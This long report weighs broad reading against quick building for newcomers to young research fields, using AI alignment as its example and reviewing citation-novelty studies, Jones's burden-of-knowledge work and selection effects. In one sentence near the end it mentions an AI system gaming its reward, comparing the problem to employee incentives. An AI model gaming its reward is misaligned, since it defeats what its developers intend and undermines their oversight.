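# Reading broadly or building quickly: what makes early researchers productive in young fields

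## What do reading broadly and building quickly mean, and what counts as productive?

Anyone who enters a research field has to divide their time between studying what others have found and doing their own research. In an old field such as physics, universities make much of this decision for students, who take years of courses and then join a supervisor's project. A young field has fewer textbooks and supervisors, so newcomers make more of the decision themselves. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have studied parts of the question using publication and career records and experiments on learning.

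A software engineer might win six months of funding to start research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. She programs well but has never published a paper. She could read broadly for three months, covering the main lines of work in alignment, then some economics on how employers get employees to act in their interest, some biology of animal learning, and some control engineering. In the fourth month, she would pick a question and spend the rest of the grant on it. Or she could build quickly, spending one month on the basics, one on experiments that last a few days each, and four on larger projects. She would read a paper when an experiment raised a question she couldn't answer.

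The reading schedule is an example of *reading broadly*, which means spending early research time on literature across many topics, including distant fields, before or alongside projects. The building schedule is an example of *building quickly*, which means starting experiments, proofs or prototypes after minimal preparation and reading as the project requires. It resembles the plan in Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), a guide for people who want to study the internal workings of AI models. The schedules differ mainly in the order and proportion of reading and building. A builder may well read as many papers in her six months as a reader does, but she will have chosen them to solve problems she had already met.

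### Kinds of reading and kinds of project

"Reading" covers at least three activities, which take very different amounts of time. One is learning the basics, which has an end point. For Nanda, it means coding a simple language model from scratch, learning four core techniques well enough to program them, and getting a rough sense of the literature, all within a month and with much of that time spent coding.

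Surveying a field's whole literature is a far larger job. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, an Arb Research project that maps the field, sorts some 800 links into dozens of research programmes. Reading them at an hour each would take twenty forty-hour weeks, most of the time covered by the engineer's grant, and the review leaves out policy, misuse and much else. In practice, researchers read selectively. According to earlier studies summarised in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), they look for quality but cannot judge it at a glance, so they rely on the author's standing and the paper's citation count. A newcomer who follows those cues will mostly read what everyone else in the field has read.

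Reading in distant fields has no natural end. The case for it is recombination, which means forming a new idea by joining existing ones, often from separate literatures. A paper on employment contracts might give the engineer an idea that nobody in alignment has had, even though it will not help her run her first experiment.

Both schedules include the basics, so evidence that preparation helps beginners does not support reading broadly in particular. Similarly, proof that reading in distant fields helps researchers would not justify spending three months on past work in alignment itself.

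Projects can similarly be divided into those done to build skill and those meant for publication. For the first kind, Nanda recommends spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with no concern for public output, and at least an hour afterwards on what went wrong. For a project meant for publication, the researcher must pick a question worth answering, check that nobody has answered it, and write the result so that strangers can use it. Practice projects don't appear in databases of papers, so a researcher who built small things for two months before her first publication looks the same there as one who spent those months reading.

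### Alignment as a young field

In this report, a young field is a research area with a short literature, unsettled methods and little agreement on its central problems. Alignment fits this definition. Its early institutions, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005), were small and separate from ordinary university departments. University groups and AI companies took up the subject in larger numbers after about 2016. Most headcounts cover "AI safety", a wider label that also includes misuse and security. By that definition, about 1,100 people worked full-time at dedicated organisations in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The true number was higher, because the count misses many academics and many groups in China.

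The literature has grown faster than the workforce. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and numbered 2,182 over the six years. That is fewer than an established science has, but more than one person can read in six months.

As for methods, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports on a sample of ten alignment papers, none of which cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is small, and someone may have repeated the work without being cited, but one would expect some such citations in a field with settled methods. On agreement, the *Shallow Review* lists programmes that start from incompatible premises. Some researchers adjust today's models by further training,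 while others think the field first needs a mathematical theory of what an agent is. Nanda writes that there is no consensus on how to define even his own speciality.

A young field gives the engineer reasons both to read and to build. Its literature is short, so reading it takes little time and simple experiments remain undone. But researchers haven't settled which problems matter, so the engineer can easily spend months building something that answers an unimportant question.

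### What studies count as success

Researchers who study science measure productivity with a handful of outcomes, chiefly because databases supply them. One is the number of papers a person publishes. Another is citations, the number of later papers that refer to a work, which serve as a proxy for its influence. A *hit paper* is among the most cited in its field and year, at a stated cut-off such as the top 5%. Novelty scores are based on which journals a paper cites together. An *atypical combination* is a pair of journals that papers cite together less often than chance would predict. The *disruption index* runs from -1 to +1 and is high when later papers cite a work without also citing that work's own sources. Studies of careers also measure whether the person is still working in the field some years later.

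One decision can push these measures in opposite directions. Suppose the engineer builds a faster version of a popular tool for inspecting language models. It is useful at once, and hundreds of papers cite it, so her citation count rises. But nearly all of those papers also cite the original tool, so her disruption score falls below zero. If she instead brings in an idea from economics, recognition may take longer. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2018) describes a study by Wang and colleagues of more than 660,000 papers from 2001. Papers whose references combined journals in new and distant pairs drew fewer citations in the first years, but were more likely to reach the most cited 1% in the long run. The economics project would therefore look like a mistake to an evaluator after two years, but might look like her best work after fifteen.

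None of these outcomes is the same as usefulness for alignment, which means making AI systems more likely to do what people intend. A citation shows that other researchers found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps because its test is easy to run. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, but a high score on such a metric may not carry over to a system in use. Researchers may also build for years on a claim that nobody has checked. A short post showing that a trusted safety test measures the wrong thing could save other teams months of work and still receive almost no citations.

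Counts of papers also miss whole topics. Work on "control", or keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, was the main subject of only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. The *Shallow Review* lists 22 outputs on control for about one year, because it includes preprints and blog posts. It acknowledges that it, too, mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. Staying in the field is no better a measure of usefulness, since a person can stay for a decade and contribute little.

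### Reference lists as a proxy for reading

Hardly anyone records what scientists read, so large studies use papers' reference lists instead. They assume that an author whose references span many fields has drawn on many fields. This method is easy to apply to millions of papers, but it is an imperfect measure of reading because authors cite some work without reading it and do not cite everything they read.

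In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury use repeated misprints to estimate how many citers read the papers they cite. A four-digit page number can be misprinted in thousands of ways, so when many papers give the same wrong number, their authors almost certainly copied it from one another. One well-known physics paper had 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint, and only 45 of those misprints were distinct. If the 45 citers who introduced these misprints had read the paper and the other 151 had copied the reference, then 45/196, or 23%, of citers read it. A fuller model, in which each new citer either consults the original or copies the reference and may add an error in either case, gives 22%. Allowing for the time that errors take to spread lowers the estimate to 17%.

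The inference from copying a reference to not reading the paper is weak, because a scientist can study a paper closely and still copy the reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this and think it rare, but they have no direct evidence that it is. Their figure of about 20% is good reason to believe that unread citations are common, but a poor estimate of how common. *A mathematical theory of citing* adds a finding by Brody and Harnad that, across papers on a large preprint server, the number of readings and the number of citations correlate at only about 0.45. This could be because people cite papers they haven't read, or because they read many papers they never cite.

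Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach in *Status drives how we cite*, asking 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. The authors rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on the research. They had found only 58% before the project began or in its early stages. They found the rest during the analysis, writing or peer review, and knew the contents of these later finds less well. So the engineer could build first, search for related work in the week before submission, and end up with a list as long and varied as a broad reader's, with no sign of which references came first. The survey depends on memory, and half of the respondents were professors, so the share of references found early may differ for newcomers.

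The opposite error, influence without citation, is harder to count and may be larger. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) examined articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, and concluded that most of the influence on them went uncited. Some work goes uncited because it is so well known. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) notes that physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper, since readers already know whose idea it was. In other cases, writers simply leave the citation out. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) found that 41% of the articles that mention a given biobank, a store of biological samples and health data, cite none of the papers that describe it.

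Ideas may not come from papers at all. Tahamtan and Bornmann asked researchers who had written landmark papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, where their ideas had come from. They named practical problems, talks with colleagues and contact with other disciplines, and said they had used the literature mainly to place an idea once they had it. Tahamtan and Bornmann stress that their sample was small and hand-picked. Their finding still raises a problem for studies that use a paper's reference list to measure both how broadly its writers read and how novel it is. When such a study finds that broad readers write more novel papers, the link may arise because both measures come from the same list.

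AI tools have recently made a varied reference list even weaker evidence of varied reading. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who adopt these models are 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cite are about four and a half months newer on average. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) finds that papers written with AI help have longer reference lists on more varied topics, but warns that these lists do not necessarily reflect deeper synthesis.

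At the extreme, the cited work does not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found such references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In biomedicine, according to a study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. At that rate, fabrication barely changes averages over millions of papers. The general widening of reference lists is a bigger problem for anyone who treats them as a record of what researchers have read.

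### Selection, survivorship and the missing experiment

Even with a perfect record of what everyone read, it would be hard to compare readers with builders, because people choose their own schedules. Someone with savings, a patient supervisor or a doctorate in another subject can spend three months reading. Someone who already codes fluently will be tempted to start building at once. If the builders then publish more, the cause may be their coding skill rather than their early start. That would be a *selection effect*, a difference in results that comes from who chose or was admitted to a path, not from the path itself. Statistical adjustment helps with traits that a database records, such as age or university, but does little to account for ambition or judgement.

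Survivorship bias arises when the people who failed drop out of view. In a hypothetical example, 100 newcomers read broadly and 100 build quickly. Twenty readers and sixty builders finish one paper each, and the readers' papers average 30 citations while the builders' average 15. A study of published papers would find reading twice as effective, but averaged over everyone who started, the readers earned 6 citations each and the builders 9. Advice has the same problem, because the people who write guides for newcomers found a method that worked for them, and those who read for a year and left the field seldom write about it.

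A randomised trial would remove most of these problems. No known study has randomly assigned new researchers to read or to build, but the design is straightforward. A funder would recruit newcomers willing to follow either schedule, give them all the same month of basics, and then assign them to groups at random. One group would start projects, another would survey the field's own literature, and a third would read in distant fields, so the trial could measure the effect of each kind of reading separately. All groups would have equal money, computing power and access to mentors. Participants would log what they read, so the organisers would not have to infer it from reference lists. The organisers would fix the outcomes in advance and count everyone they had assigned, including those who quit. They would count papers, and judges who did not know the assignments would rate the work for usefulness.

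The main obstacle is the number of people the trial needs. Suppose half of the builders produce something the judges rate as useful, and reading raises that to 60%. The trial would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Together, the two groups would outnumber the technical safety researchers counted in 2025. AI safety research fellowships could supply enough participants, since organisers expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, but many programmes would have to pool their intakes and assign timetables by lottery.

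The trial would also have to run for years. At six months, the builders would have had five months to produce something and the readers at most three, so an early count of papers would favour building regardless of how much the reading helped.

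## Do papers that combine distant literatures have more impact?

Papers are most likely to become highly cited when they cite mostly familiar combinations of earlier work and a few unusual ones. This finding comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which covers the reference lists of 17.9 million articles published between 1950 and 2000. Later researchers have disputed how far the finding holds within single fields and whether it has much to do with novelty.

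### Scoring a reference list

Uzzi and colleagues treat each journal as a body of knowledge, and a paper that cites articles from two journals as combining two of them. They ask how often other papers make the same combination.

They list every pair of references in a paper's bibliography. A 1980 paper on making compounds found in cannabis cited 11 articles, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. They then replace each article with the journal that published it. In the cannabis paper, this pairs the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* six times. Finally, they add up the pairs from every paper published in 1980 to get each journal pair's observed frequency for that year.

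Raw counts of how often two journals are cited together are misleading, because heavily cited journals often appear together by chance. In 1980, papers cited *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* 454 times, and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* with *Life Sciences* 469 times. To estimate how often each pair would appear by chance, Uzzi and colleagues shuffled all 302 million citations in the database. They randomly reassigned which papers cited which, but kept the number of references in each paper, the number of citations it received, and their timing the same. Averaged over ten shuffles, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* appeared together 256 times, and the other two journals 3,147 times. The first pair is therefore more common than chance would predict, while the second is much rarer despite its slightly higher count.

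The comparison gives each pair a score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The expected frequency is the average across the ten shuffled databases, and the standard deviation measures how much the frequency varied among them. Suppose papers in one year cite a machine-learning journal and an economics journal together 40 times, the shuffled databases average 100, and the standard deviation is 15. Then z = (40 − 100) / 15 = −4. The pair is atypical because it appears four standard deviations less often than expected by chance. A pair with a z-score above zero is conventional.

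A paper with 55 pairs has 55 z-scores, which Uzzi and colleagues reduce to two numbers. The first is the median, which describes the bulk of the bibliography. A paper has high conventionality if its median is in the upper half of all papers. The second is the 10th percentile, which describes the most unusual pairs. A paper has high novelty if its 10th percentile is below zero, which means at least about a tenth of its pairs are rarer than expected by chance.

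A paper can reach that tenth with very few distant references. A list of 40 references contains 780 pairs. If 37 come from the home field and three from a distant one, 3 × 37 = 111 pairs, or 14%, join the two fields. The paper counts as novel if all those pairs are rarer than expected by chance. In a list of 15 references, one distant reference is enough.

### Familiar work with a few unusual pairs

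In this study, a hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The table gives the results for papers published between 1990 and 2000. The last column can be calculated from the other two figures in each row.

| Reference list | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality, high novelty | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| High conventionality, low novelty | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
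| Low conventionality, high novelty | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Low conventionality, low novelty | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Papers that combined a conventional core with some unusual pairs became hits almost twice as often as the average paper. They were also the rarest group. Half of all hits came from conventional papers with no such pairs, because those papers were so common. A researcher can therefore write an influential paper without drawing on a distant literature.

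"Low conventionality" is relative here, since even the less conventional papers mostly cited journals that other papers often cite together. Only 2.67% of papers in the 1990s had a median z-score below zero, and half had a median above 99.5. The hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, so the papers most likely to be hits had more conventional bibliographies than most. Papers with unusual pairs did better at every level of conventionality, but the advantage disappeared when Uzzi and colleagues looked beyond the most unusual fifth or so of each paper's pairs. This is evidence for adding something unfamiliar to a solid knowledge of one's own field, but not for filling a bibliography with material from everywhere.

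Most papers in the 1990s did not have high novelty by this definition, but the study's figures for the share that did are inconsistent. The share is 40.7% in the text, while the shares in the table add up to about 33%.

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, applied the method to almost 38 million papers in another database and found the same basic pattern. In every decade they could test, papers that combined high conventionality with high novelty again had the highest hit rate. The rate for the 1990s was 7.85%, lower than the original 9.11%. It fell from 9.08% for papers from the 1960s to 7.37% for papers from the 2000s.

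Co-authors can help a researcher find unusual combinations. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, 49.7% of papers with three or more authors had high novelty, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers, and the larger teams' papers were no less conventional overall. A co-author from another field can supply the distant reference and years of knowledge about it, which may be why Shi and Evans associate surprising work with researchers from distant disciplines. A newcomer might get as much from talking to an economist for an afternoon as from reading economics for a month.

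Scientists may also cite conventional work to make a strange idea easier to accept. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him find them. If so, a bibliography is partly a record of how scientists presented an idea, and conventional reading would matter more for writing the paper than for having the idea.

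### New combinations are riskier and slower

A pair of journals can be rare without being new. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, searched for pairs that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. They studied the papers published in 2001 whose slow start Tahamtan and Bornmann describe. A new pair scored close to 0 if the two journals were often cited with the same third journals, because such a pair was easy to make. It scored close to 1 if they shared few of these third journals. A paper's novelty is the sum of the scores of its new pairs.

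One of their examples is a discovery about valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Doctors had used it widely without knowing how it worked. Peter Klein and his colleagues connected what was known about the drug with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. They guessed that the drug blocked the enzyme, and tested the guess by comparing its effects with those of a chemical already known to do so. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Only nine of the pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, but they were enough to put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. The paper later led other researchers to study the drug as a treatment for cancer.

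Wang and colleagues found no new pair in 89% of papers, and only one in more than half of the rest. They called the most novel 1% of papers in each field "highly novel" and compared them with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. After 15 years, the highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the most cited 10% and 15% higher odds of being in the least cited 10%, relative to landing in the middle 80%. Their odds of reaching the most cited 1% were 57% higher, but the absolute increase is small, since a 1% chance would rise to about 1.6%.

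The figures probably understate the risk of trying a new combination. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if at least one later paper reused it within three years. This was a sensible way to remove accidental combinations, and they ran checks on the rule, but it also removes serious attempts that nobody followed up. A newcomer cannot know in advance whether others will reuse her combination.

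Highly novel papers started slowly, but by the fourth year they were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1%. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pair but ranked below the top 1% for novelty, took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage.

The extra citations came largely from other fields. When Wang and colleagues counted only those citations, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited 1%. Among citations from their own field, these papers had no significant advantage, and for the first seven years they were at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that resistance to unfamiliar ideas could explain this, but a simpler explanation could be that the work is less useful to researchers in its own field. Either way, a newcomer's first evaluators will mostly come from her own field, where novel work does worst.

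Some audiences respond to novel papers without delay. *Technological impact of biomedical research*, a 2020 study of citations from patents to papers, found that inventors cited novel biomedical papers sooner than other papers. It attributes this to novel papers covering less popular topics, where fewer papers compete for attention. Someone whose work is meant for engineers rather than academics might therefore get a quicker response, though biomedical patents are quite different from software tools for AI models.

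### New topics may come from narrow search

Citations show which ideas other people used, but not where those ideas began. Someone who brings a known technique into a new field may collect many citations without starting a new line of research. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) tried to separate the origin of ideas from their later use by studying patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, tiny structures made of carbon atoms. Scientists discovered fullerenes in 1985 and nanotubes a few years later, so the field was young for much of the period the patents cover.

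They ran a topic model on the abstracts of 2,384 groups of patents, each group covering one invention. A topic model is a program that sorts words into themes based on which ones tend to appear in the same documents. They set the model to produce 100 topics, which three nanotechnology experts then labelled. A patent counted as originating a topic if it belonged strongly enough to that topic and dated from the topic's first 12 months, and 189 patents met both criteria.

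Kaplan and Vakili measured the breadth of each patent from the earlier patents it cited. A patent scored high on distance if those earlier patents belonged to technical classes far from its own, and high on diversity if they were spread over many classes. Patents that drew on distant classes received more citations, as the theory of recombination predicts. But distance and diversity both made a patent less likely to originate a topic, and new topics tended to come from inventors who had drawn on a narrow range of earlier work.

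Patents that originated a topic were also more likely to be highly cited. With other characteristics held at their averages, they had a 7.2% chance of reaching the most cited 5%, against 2.4% for other patents. Breadth therefore helped citations directly but hurt them by making new topics less likely, and its total effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, only 20 of the 189 topic-originating patents were highly cited.

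Kaplan and Vakili favour the explanation that a person has to know an area well to notice what doesn't fit. For example, someone who has spent months training language models may see that a standard safety test gives odd results, while a newcomer with a clever analogy would accept the test as it is. If this explanation is right, it supports depth in one area but doesn't favour building over reading. Depth might come from either, and a researcher who cites a narrow range of work may have read a great deal within that range.

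I would not put too much weight on one technology, especially since patent citations come partly from lawyers and examiners. There is also contrary evidence from Kwon, Youtie and Porter (2020), who studied scientific papers in synthetic biology, autonomous vehicles and drug delivery using nanotechnology. They found that atypical combinations were associated with work on emerging topics. Both results could be true if specialists tend to start topics and people with wider knowledge help those topics grow, but neither study tested that.

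Starting a new topic may also go unrewarded for some time. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant relationship between introducing new topics and citations over five years, although other kinds of novelty predicted more citations. New topics brought more citations only when other researchers took them up. This is a concern in a small field like alignment, where a topic may fail to catch on because the few people who could pursue it are busy.

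### Does the score measure novelty?

Critics have raised three kinds of problem with these scores, concerning the journals, the shuffling and the meaning of novelty itself.

Journals are only a rough guide to a paper's subject. In a 2014 follow-up using different data, Boyack and Klavans found the same overall pattern as Uzzi and colleagues, but also strong effects from particular disciplines and journals. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) reports that Boyack and Klavans traced 9.4% of all atypical combinations to three multidisciplinary journals. These journals publish work from many fields, so an unusual pair of journals may contain two papers on the same subject. For example, an alignment researcher who cites an AI paper from a general science journal may not have read anything outside AI.

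The pattern also varied between disciplines in the original data. Papers with high conventionality and high novelty had the best hit rate in 64.4% of 243 subfields, while those with high novelty and low conventionality did best in 20.3%.

Bradley and colleagues found a deeper problem with the original shuffling method. It can swap a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology from the same year, even though physicists almost never cite entomology. When the team shuffled references this way, a set of applied physics papers went from one genetics reference to 1,496. The shuffled papers therefore cite far more distant work than real papers do. Compared with that baseline, ordinary citations within a discipline look very conventional, and a modest number of citations across disciplines can look surprisingly rare.

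They repeated the analysis for applied physics, immunology and metabolism, swapping references only within each set of papers. This matched real citation habits much better, and the universal pattern disappeared. In immunology and metabolism, conventionality went with high citations and novelty did not. In applied physics it was the other way round. The best-performing groups also changed with the cut-offs for a hit and for high novelty. Three areas are too few to describe the typical field, but they show that we can't assume the average over all of science applies to a particular field.

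The method is especially hard to apply to alignment because it depends on journals, and much of the alignment literature consists of conference papers, preprints and blog posts. Ke and colleagues excluded conference papers to follow the original procedure, so they could score little of a bibliography full of conference papers and forum posts.

Even a good measure of unusual combinations might not measure novelty. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested both scores on 230,854 physics articles. The atypicality score of Uzzi and colleagues overlapped heavily with standard measures of interdisciplinarity, which reflect how many disciplines a paper draws on and how far apart they are. The score for new pairs reflected the general structure of the citation network and did not distinguish well between novel articles and others. The two scores often identified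 different articles as novel, and both missed some that had led to Nobel Prizes or that experts considered groundbreaking.

Fontana and colleagues point out that giant magnetoresistance, which won the 2007 Nobel Prize in physics, came from a single area, while the laser spectroscopy honoured in 2005 combined several. They also compare ideas with carbon atoms, which form diamond or graphite depending on how they are joined. Two papers can cite the same journals but combine the ideas differently, and neither score would show the difference.

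Uzzi and colleagues had already shown that interdisciplinary combinations are not necessarily atypical. In their 1990s data, only 40.1% of interdisciplinary journal pairs were cited together less often than chance would predict. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research*, for example, belong to different disciplines, yet papers cite them together constantly. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a paper's overall score can still mostly reflect how interdisciplinary it is, even if atypical pairs are a small part of interdisciplinary citation.

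Bornmann and colleagues (2019) checked the scores more directly, by comparing them with labels that biomedical experts had attached to papers they recommended, such as one for new findings. A score based on the method of Uzzi and colleagues mostly matched the experts' labels, while the score of Wang and colleagues mostly did not. The experts labelled only papers they had chosen to recommend, so we can learn little from this about ordinary work. Still, this test and the physics study are both reasons to be more cautious about Wang and colleagues' score for new pairs, and so about the size of the risks and delays it suggests.

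### Novel results, methods and theories

Another approach is to look at a paper's claims of novelty instead of its references. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find claims of a new theory, method or results in the introductions of 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*. About 61% of the articles contained only claims of new results, and 37% contained all three kinds.

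Zhao and colleagues found that articles with only new results received about 19% more citations over five years than articles claiming all three kinds of novelty, after adjusting for team size, author reputation, field and other factors. Their odds of reaching the most cited 1% were 43% higher. Articles with new methods and results but no new theory received even more citations, but there were only 41 of them, too few to support much of a conclusion.

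One reading is that a paper is easier to use when most of it is familiar, because other researchers can cite a surprising result without first accepting an unfamiliar theory and learning an unfamiliar method. That would fit the reference-list studies, in which a conventional core was valuable. It would also be mildly encouraging for someone who wants to build quickly, since a beginner can apply a standard method to a question nobody has tried.

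However, the categories look suspicious. Only 41 of more than 15,000 articles were classed as having a new method and new results without a new theory, yet that describes a great many ordinary papers. The language model may have tended to mark either results alone or everything at once. Zhao and colleagues checked it by hand on only 50 articles, where it scored 0.77 out of 1. Counting citations for only five years may also favour simpler papers, if more ambitious ones take longer to attract citations. A selective journal had accepted all of the articles, so the study cannot show how a newcomer's first attempt would fare.

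### From a bibliography to a month of reading

Suppose the engineer with six months of funding has spent one month on the basics of alignment and is wondering whether to spend one of her remaining five on economics. We can make a rough calculation from the hit rates that Uzzi and colleagues report, if we generously assume that unusual pairs *cause* the higher rate.

Without the economics, she writes a conventional paper with a 5.82% chance of becoming a hit. With a useful idea from economics, the chance is 9.11%. But the month of reading takes a fifth of her remaining time, and we can suppose it cuts her expected output by a fifth as well. If the reading always produced a useful idea, she would come out ahead, at 0.8 × 9.11 = 7.3%. If it did so one time in four, she would end up at 5.3% and would do better to keep building. She breaks even when the chance of finding something useful is about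 44%.

No one knows a beginner's chance of success, but I suspect it is well below 44% for a month of unguided reading. It could be much higher if she already has a specific problem and a reason to think economists have worked on it. The problem of an AI system gaming its reward, for instance, resembles problems that economists study in employees' pay. If she spent only three days searching instead of a month, or about 2% of five months, she would need roughly a 4% chance of success to break even.

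We can't tell from bibliographies which of these she should expect to work, because they don't record how or when an author found a reference, and they leave out everyone who read widely but never finished a paper.

A funder who supports a hundred newcomers can accept more failures in exchange for a few large successes, but the engineer has only one grant.

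## How much must a newcomer know before contributing?

The calculation about economics assumed that the engineer could write a conventional alignment paper after one month of basics. In most sciences, she would need much longer. How much longer depends on the *burden of knowledge*, the amount a newcomer must learn to reach the research frontier, which grows as a field accumulates results. The economist Benjamin Jones built the standard model of this burden in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005) and published a revised version in a journal (Jones, 2009).

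### How inventors choose what to learn

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle. Each point is a type of knowledge, such as electronics or biochemistry, and has a depth, which is how much a person must learn to reach the frontier there. Someone starting out either takes an ordinary job or becomes an inventor. An inventor picks a place on the circle and a breadth, meaning the stretch of the circle to master. The price of entry is then:

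cost of education = (breadth × depth)^ε

Here ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises with the amount to be learned.

An inventor who knows more facts and methods has more ideas, but inventors who crowd into the same specialty duplicate one another's work. Each inventor widens her expertise until learning a little more would cost as much as it would earn. In the model, such inventors always spend the same proportion of their lifetime income on education. As the economy grows and inventions become more valuable, each generation therefore buys more education, even if the frontier of knowledge has not moved.

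Whether expertise narrows depends on how fast the field deepens. In the simplest case, where ε is 1, the cost of education rises in proportion to the amount learned. Suppose inventors now spend twice as much on education as the previous generation did. They can cover only two-thirds of the old breadth if depth has tripled, but a third more than before if depth has grown by half. Longer training by itself is therefore weak evidence of a heavier burden. It is much better evidence when expertise also narrows, because people who learn more and still cover less are probably facing a deeper field.

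Narrow expertise then leads to teamwork. Each idea in the model needs knowledge from some stretch of the circle, and an inventor who doesn't know that whole stretch has to find partners. An idea that needs a quarter of the circle takes three people if each knows a tenth, or five if each knows a twentieth. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

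The model also predicts, less obviously, that inventors start work at about the same age however deep their field is. Fewer people enter a field that is hard to enter, so those who do face less competition. Entry adjusts until inventors in every field can expect the same lifetime income, and they then get the same amount of education. In a field twice as deep, they master half the breadth.

### First inventions at 29

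To test these predictions, Jones used 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents list inventors' names but not their ages, so he looked up birth dates on a public-records website and found about 56,000.

Age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25. Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed technical field between consecutive patents, and found that the probability fell by about 6% per decade. He focused on solo inventors because a team can change fields by adding a member. Later lecture slides by Jones (2022), *Human Capital and Innovation*, suggest that teams did this, since inventors who worked in teams kept their breadth while solo inventors narrowed.

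Age at first patent hardly varied across fields. Inventors were about 29 at their first patent in 30 of the 36 technical categories, and the age was nearly the same for nuclear technology as for furniture. Team size varied widely, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones also counted the patents that each patent cited, directly or through other patents, as a rough measure of the knowledge behind an invention. Inventions with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, but a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a first patent at most 0.1 years later.

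The uniform age at first invention across fields is partly a product of the method. Jones could not see patents from before 1975, so to be reasonably sure of catching first inventions, he kept only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35. The average age of almost any group within that range will be near 30. He got similar results with other age ranges, but they have the same weakness. He also had birth dates for only about 7.5% of American inventors, mainly those who had once kept a patent in their own name instead of assigning it to an employer. The differences in team size do not depend on birth dates, so the evidence that deep fields need more collaborators is stronger than the evidence that people in every field start at the same age.

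For a newcomer to a deep field, the patent evidence suggests learning a small area thoroughly and finding people who know the rest. It doesn't show how to learn that area, because patent records don't cover how inventors spent the years before their first patent.

### Great discoveries now come later in life

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, examined 544 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors whom almanacs of technology credit with major advances. Their average age at the time of the achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because the population aged. If more researchers are 50, more discoveries will come from 50-year-olds.

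Jones used US census data to separate this effect from changes in when people do their best work. He attributes about 60% of the rise to those changes, all of which came at the start of careers. He estimates that great American innovators became active at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the later start by achieving more in old age (also reported in the published version, Jones 2010).

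The world wars were close to an experiment on training. Jones studied laureates who had finished a first degree but not a doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They were no different in talent from people at the same stage in other years, but they completed their doctorates about two years later. Those caught by the Second World War also did their prize-winning work two to three years later, although the First World War had little effect on when laureates did theirs. Jones concludes that scientists had to make up the training they had lost.

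This is good evidence that scientists need preparation, but poor evidence that they need to read, because war interrupted research as well as study, and a doctorate consists largely of supervised research. A student may spend a few months of a five-year doctorate reading and the rest building.

Institutions could also delay careers even if scientists didn't need to know more than before. According to the blog Nintil, the average age at which researchers won their first R01, a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health, rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. If funders prefer long records, that alone would produce such a rise. Jones replies that economists, who rarely need large grants, also do their prize-winning work later than they used to. He adds that as training has grown longer, expertise has narrowed, which is what we would expect if scientists had more to learn. But a job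 market that rewards long records may also reward people for staying in one specialty, so institutions might partly explain both trends.

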